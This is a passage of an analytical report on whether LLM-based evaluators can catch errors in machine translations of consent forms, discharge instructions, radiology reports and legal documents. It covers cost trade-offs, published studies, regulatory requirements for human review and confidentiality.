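Human review also misses errors, as the expert's result shows, although some of the expert's misses reflect disagreement about which errors count as major. A person and a model together should do better than either alone. If their misses were independent, both would miss only about 4 of the 50 errors. The real number is probably higher because some errors are hard for both to see.

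When the evaluator lists no errors, a serious error is less likely but still possible. Suppose GPT-5.4 marks something in 400 of the 1,000 segments, including 37 of the 50 that have a major error. The other 13 are among the 600 unmarked segments, so the chance of a major error in an unmarked segment is 2.2%, down from 5% before the check. Even with no false alarms, 13 of the 963 unmarked segments, or 1.3%, would have a major error.

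Whether a 2.2% chance of a major error in an unmarked segment is acceptable depends on how much a missed error costs. If reviewing a segment costs $2 and a missed error costs $5,000 on average, skipping the review saves $2 but adds an expected loss of $108. Skipping would save money only if the chance of a major error were below 1 in 2,500. For a product description where a missed error costs $20, the expected loss is 43 cents, so skipping makes sense.

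If the segments were as long and difficult as those in the study, where GPT-5.4 listed more than five errors per segment, it would probably leave far fewer than 600 unmarked. Staff who face thousands of marks will be tempted to hide the minor ones, but hiding them raises the number of missed errors from 13 to 19.

### Why a consent form may be different

Popov and colleagues took their passages from literature, news, speech and social media, and favoured those that systems had translated differently. An evaluator could do worse on a consent form, which has drug names, abbreviations, standard legal wording and conditions such as "unless your doctor has told you otherwise". It could also do better, because an instruction such as "Do not eat after midnight" is easier to check than a line of fiction.

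The translations in the study also contained almost no omissions. The two expert annotations used as the gold standard recorded about 0.01 per segment, or roughly six across all 600 translations. The 74.7% figure is therefore almost no evidence of whether GPT-5.4 would notice a missing warning. The severity grades also don't measure how much an error could harm a patient, because the linguists judged how much it mattered to a reader of the text.

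How often serious errors occur also depends on the language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* compares AI and professional translations of the instructions that patients receive when they leave hospital. Professional translators who didn't know the source of each translation judged 148 sections per language. These are the shares of sections with an error that could affect the patient's care:

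| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

In Somali, the output usually contains serious errors, so the hospital needs another translator more than an evaluator to sort it. Professional translations also had harmful errors in every language, which supports a second check on human work.

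According to the review *Beyond translation*, Kong and colleagues found in 2025 that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated more than 90% of sentences in Spanish and Chinese discharge instructions without an error that could affect understanding or care. This may be consistent with the 52% for Chinese. If 90% of sentences are free of such errors and errors are independent, a section of seven sentences has a 52% chance of containing at least one sentence with an error. Patients receive whole documents, so a hospital should ask how many whole documents are safe.

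### Tests on radiology reports and critical errors

In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) tested two LLM evaluators on medical text. DeepL translated 310 German radiology reports into English, and eight radiologists scored and corrected the translations. They rated 65% of the translations good or excellent, but some of the errors were dangerous. In one report, "Mehrsklerosierung", which means increased hardening of tissue, became "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. Another translation confused a joint between the bones of a finger or toe with the joint at the base of a toe.

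All eight radiologists read the same 30 reports, which Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 then scored without a reference. The researchers measured how well the scores identified reports that needed review, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When one poor rating was enough to mark a report for review, no automatic method did significantly better than guessing, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.65. When at least two radiologists had to rate a report poorly, Claude reached 0.79 and GPT-5.1 0.77, while conventional metrics stayed at 0.64 or below.

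The first result may be weak partly because the standard was unreliable. The radiologists' scores hardly agreed (alpha of 0.08), so one strict radiologist could put a report in the "needs review" group. The second result is more encouraging, but it is based on only eight reports that needed review, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Because the study tested overall scores, it doesn't show whether the models could identify or explain the "multiple sclerosis" error.

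Seibold and colleagues argue that corrections are a more reliable standard than scores because the radiologists' corrected versions were very similar, with an average BLEU of 83 out of 100. But all the radiologists edited the same DeepL text, so the words that nobody changed also raised this score. A small model trained on the corrections predicted fairly well which passages most radiologists would edit (AUC of 0.73). Its predictions can help direct a reader's attention, but they are far from accurate enough to justify skipping the other passages.

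Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, asked models only whether an English–German translation contained a critical error. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), on which guessing scores about 0. GPT-4o scored between 0.33 and 0.42 on WMT's 2021 data, depending on the prompt, and between 0.95 and 0.97 on a newer dataset built with artificial errors. A hospital that tests an evaluator only by planting errors in good translations could therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy.

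In WMT's 2022 data, 5.5% of the translations had a critical error, close to the 5% in the hospital example. GPT-4o's MCC was 0.55 with the basic prompt. The scores Chopra and colleagues report imply that it flagged nearly all the translations with critical errors, but that about two out of three flags were false alarms. For a consent form, this is much better than having few false alarms but missing many errors. Fine-tuning raised the MCC of the smaller GPT-4o-mini to 0.92 on the 2022 data but only to 0.51 on the 2021 data, although the training set included examples from both years. An evaluator that does well on one collection of critical errors may still miss errors in another.

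In legal translation, a fluent term may refer to the wrong legal concept. In German court procedure, for example, a "Revision" is an appeal on points of law. An English translation that calls it a "revision" looks natural, but readers can't tell that someone is appealing. *TransLaw* (2025) cites a study of Swiss legal texts in which LLMs chose unsuitable legal terms and invented others. An evaluator with the same gaps in its knowledge could accept such terms.

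*SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for Swiss legal translation, uses an LLM evaluator that writes a short explanation and then gives a score from 0 to 1. The prompt includes a "golden" human translation, and the evaluator bases its score on it. This works for comparing translation systems on documents that humans have already translated. A court clerk with a new judgment has no golden translation, so good results with this method would not show that an LLM can check a translation of that judgment using the source alone.

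### Doses, negations, names and missing text

The most harmful errors are often only a word or a digit long, and ordinary software can easily catch some of them. If the source contains "500 mg four times per day", a program can check that "500" and "mg" appear in the translation. It has to allow for local formats, since 1.5 mg is written "1,5 mg" in German. It would miss the error in "Take two tablets daily", because the dose in the German sentence is written entirely in words ("zweimal", twice, and "halbe", half). A program can also check a name that should stay the same, but it has trouble with one that changes script or grammatical ending.

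Question answering is another way to check such details. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) present the method in *AskQE*, and later used question-answer tables of this kind in their study of English speakers deciding whether to share Spanish translations. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the facts in the English source, and a second model removes any that the source doesn't support.
2. Llama 3 writes questions about the source, using the remaining facts.
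3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
4. Llama 3 answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
5. Software compares the two answers and averages their similarity over all questions.

The method suits doses and numbers, since about a quarter of the questions on COVID-19 texts asked about an amount or extent. It can also reveal an omission, because the back-translation won't contain the answer. But it can only find errors in details that a question asks about, and wrote just over three questions per segment. The method also had trouble with words that change intensity. Ki and colleagues count a change from "small" to "very small" as minor, but a patient who should return to hospital if the pain is "severe" could be harmed if the translation says only "pain".

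In tests with artificial errors, the average similarity of the answers was 0.82 for misspellings and 0.50 for changed meanings. With real errors in biomedical translations, it was 0.72 for segments whose worst error was minor and 0.69 for those with a critical error. These last two averages are too close for any cutoff between them to separate the groups reliably.

Ki and colleagues also simulated a user who accepts or rejects each biomedical translation. Decisions based on AskQE matched those based on human error marks in 75.75% of cases, compared with 61.0% for xCOMET's error marks. However, one of their simpler rules, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, matched in 74.19% of cases. Segments had an average of 3.4 questions, so this rule must have accepted nearly every translation. Most of the translations were evidently acceptable, so AskQE's accuracy is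 weak evidence that it catches the dangerous ones.

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), 65 physicians who knew no Chinese read 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions and decided whether to give a patient Google's Chinese translation. One group saw a quality label based on the trained metric COMET-QE, and the other saw a back-translation.

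The quality labels improved the physicians' decisions overall, counting their confidence as well as their accuracy, and the back-translations did not, but the result was the opposite for the sentences with the greatest clinical risk. One sentence prescribed two antibiotics, 100 mg twice a day and 500 mg four times a day, and bilingual physicians judged its translation highly risky. Of the physicians with a back-translation, 94% rejected it, compared with 53% of those with a quality label. Inaccurate labels were part of the reason. COMET-QE gave its best label to two of the nine translations with at least moderate clinical risk, and its worst label to only two.

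Back-translation didn't expose every error either. One sentence told the patient to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin, and the bilingual physicians had rated its translation mildly risky. Only 31% of the back-translation group and 23% of the label group made the right decision about it. The physicians had more confidence in the quality labels (2.6 out of 5) than in Google Translate (1.6), although the labels were worse than back-translation at exposing dangerous errors.

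This study tested a trained metric, and a current LLM might have caught more of the nine risky translations. Its main lesson still applies, because a physician can't check a single label. In a survey afterwards, participants asked to be told clearly whether the translation was correct, with an explanation of where the errors were and categories that matter in medicine. An LLM's error list can provide all of this, but a physician who knows no Chinese still needs a translator to verify it.

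### Detecting segments without errors

An organization that wants to skip review needs to know which segments are free of errors. The error-free segment task at WMT (2026) tests whether an evaluator can identify them without seeing a reference. A segment counts as error-free if human annotators marked no error and gave it a score of at least 85 out of 100. Problems of style, register and local format count as errors, so the standard is stricter than most hospitals need for readability, but it still depends on the annotators noticing every wrong dose.

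The task ranks evaluators by MCC, which treats both kinds of mistake alike. Suppose 500 of 1,000 segments are error-free:

| | Error-free segments cleared | Faulty segments cleared | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 300 | 25 | 0.59 |
| Evaluator B | 475 | 200 | 0.59 |

A website owner might prefer B because it saves more work, but a hospital should choose A, and even A clears too many faulty segments for a consent form. One of WMT's baselines labels every segment as faulty, which gets no credit under MCC even though sending everything to a person is the safest policy. WMT also plans to report precision and recall. For a hospital, the most useful figure is precision among the cleared segments, which is 92% for A and 70% for B.

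Garland and Berger tuned their GPT-5.4 evaluator before the official results and preferred a prompt that didn't depend on an exact cutoff, because nobody knew how strict the new annotators would be. A hospital should instead choose its cutoff by the number of harmful errors it lets through. When a segment had two human annotations, Garland and Berger counted it as error-free if the average score was at least 85 and at least one annotator had marked no errors, so a segment could pass even if the other annotator had found one. For medical text, one credible report of a wrong dose should be enough to fail a segment.

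### Who has to review the translation

For some documents, the law settles whether a person must review the translation. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires health care organizations to provide language services, as Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*. A regulation issued under it in 2024, 45 CFR 92.201, deals with machine translation directly. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

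- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A consent form usually meets all three conditions, and dosage instructions meet at least the second. The 2024 text makes no exception for translations that software has judged to be good, so the review is still required when an LLM evaluator lists no errors. The reviewer must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages, so an employee who just speaks some Spanish doesn't qualify. Such rules can be amended, so a hospital should check the current text before setting its procedure.

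*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* distinguishes medical translators, who work with written documents, from medical interpreters, who work with speech. A hospital that employs interpreters may therefore still lack qualified reviewers for its leaflets.

A named person must often take responsibility for an official translation. US immigration rules (8 CFR 103.2) require a full English translation of any foreign-language document, and the translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate. An evaluator can help the translator find mistakes before signing, but it can't certify the translation in their place.

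In criminal cases in the European Union, Directive 2010/64/EU gives suspects who don't understand the language a right to written translations of essential documents, including charges and judgments. The translations must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair. The directive doesn't prescribe how to achieve this, so the authorities could use an evaluator, but they remain responsible if the translation is wrong.

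ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, also requires a second person to compare the whole translation with the source. ISO 18587 covers machine translation that a qualified person fully corrects. Both standards are voluntary unless a contract or client requires them. An agency that promises to follow ISO 17100 breaks that promise if its reviser reads only the marked passages.

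### Keeping the text confidential

To check a translation with an outside model, an organization has to send the model both the source and the translation. If a different company produced the translation, a second company receives the patient's data. The three-model method that had the highest F1 in the English–Russian study would send the text to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The organization has to weigh the extra errors this method finds against the extra disclosure.

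In the United States, a hospital that sends identifiable patient data to an AI provider generally needs a contract binding the provider to the privacy rules of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to translate discharge instructions through a cloud service approved for such data. A model that evaluates translations can run in the same environment. Public chatbots usually come without a HIPAA contract. Lawyers have a similar duty to protect client information, and the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises them to get clients' informed consent before entering it into AI tools that learn from their input.

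Another option is to remove identifying details first, as Seibold and colleagues did before sending reports to DeepL. This protects patients, but the evaluator can't check the removed details. If software replaces every name and date with a placeholder, the model can't detect a wrong operation date in the translation. Local software would have to compare those items separately.

A model that runs on the organization's own computers avoids disclosing the text to an outside company, but it is somewhat less accurate. Guttmann and colleagues had to leave out the rest of the document so that their small models would fit on ordinary graphics cards. An evaluator that reads one paragraph at a time can't detect that a consent form uses two names for the same procedure in different paragraphs. The small models also produced more unusable entries. Software discarded 13% to 18% of the errors Gemma 3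 listed, compared with 4% to 7% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

### The case for using an evaluator anyway

If an imperfect check is ruled out, the translation often goes unchecked or is never made. Anyaegbuna and colleagues report that 27.3 million US residents prefer a language other than English, and that professional translation is costly and often unavailable when clinicians need it. Carreras Tartak and colleagues write that most emergency patients who prefer another language still receive their discharge instructions in English. When clinicians do get a translation, they often do so by pasting the text into Google Translate, and nobody reviews the result.

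The translations themselves can be very good. Two physicians and two medical interpreters evaluated 100 Spanish translations by Claude, and only one scored low enough to trigger a further review, which found it acceptable. This is strong evidence for Spanish at one hospital, but it doesn't rule out rare failures. Even with no unacceptable translations in 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

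Broader studies tend to use weaker measures. Anyaegbuna and colleagues had four LLMs translate 22 medical documents into eight languages, then translated the results back and measured their similarity to the English originals. The average similarity was at least 0.92 for every model, even with languages such as Haitian Creole, and the researchers conclude that leading models preserve medical meaning. But professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.99, so the measure probably rewards translations that stay close to the English wording. A high average also can't replace a check for specific errors, because a wrong digit in a long leaflet would hardly change the score.

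An evaluator can help most where reviewers are scarce. In the hospital example, suppose a translator has time for only 100 of the 1,000 segments. A random selection would contain about 5 of the 50 major errors. If the evaluator chooses the segments and one in five of them contains a major error, the translator sees 20. That is four times as many for the same money, but 30 remain. For critical text, the hospital still needs to have the other 900 segments reviewed before a patient relies on them. It could reasonably publish a page about parking or visiting hours after the partial review.

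The conditions for responsible use therefore depend on what happens to the unmarked text:

| Use | Defensible if |
|---|---|
| Second check after a qualified translator has read everything | The translator verifies each new mark, and the data protection is adequate |
| Deciding what a translator reviews first | Someone reviews all critical text before release, however good its score |
| Helping staff who don't know the target language | They use it to stop doubtful translations and never to approve critical ones |
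| Publishing unmarked segments without review | Errors would do little harm, no rule requires review, and tests in the same language and type of text show an acceptable error rate |
| Certifying a legal or official document | A qualified person checks the whole translation and takes responsibility |

In all of these uses, software should send a translation for review if the evaluator fails to return an answer. A content filter blocked two of the 704 translations that Anyaegbuna and colleagues requested, probably because of anatomical or disease-related words. A filter could block an evaluator in the same way, and a program that turns a missing answer into an empty error list would then pass the translation as error-free.

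Testing whether an evaluator can clear translations without human review takes more data than most organizations have. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) offers a practical model for a smaller test. It uses LLMs to label 3,000 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, and compares the labels with human labels for 500 of them. But if people checked 500 segments that an evaluator had cleared and found no major errors, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. To show that the rate is below the 1 in 2,500 from the hospital example, they would have to check about 7,500 cleared segments and find no major errors. At $2 per segment, that would cost $15,000 for one language, and the hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model.
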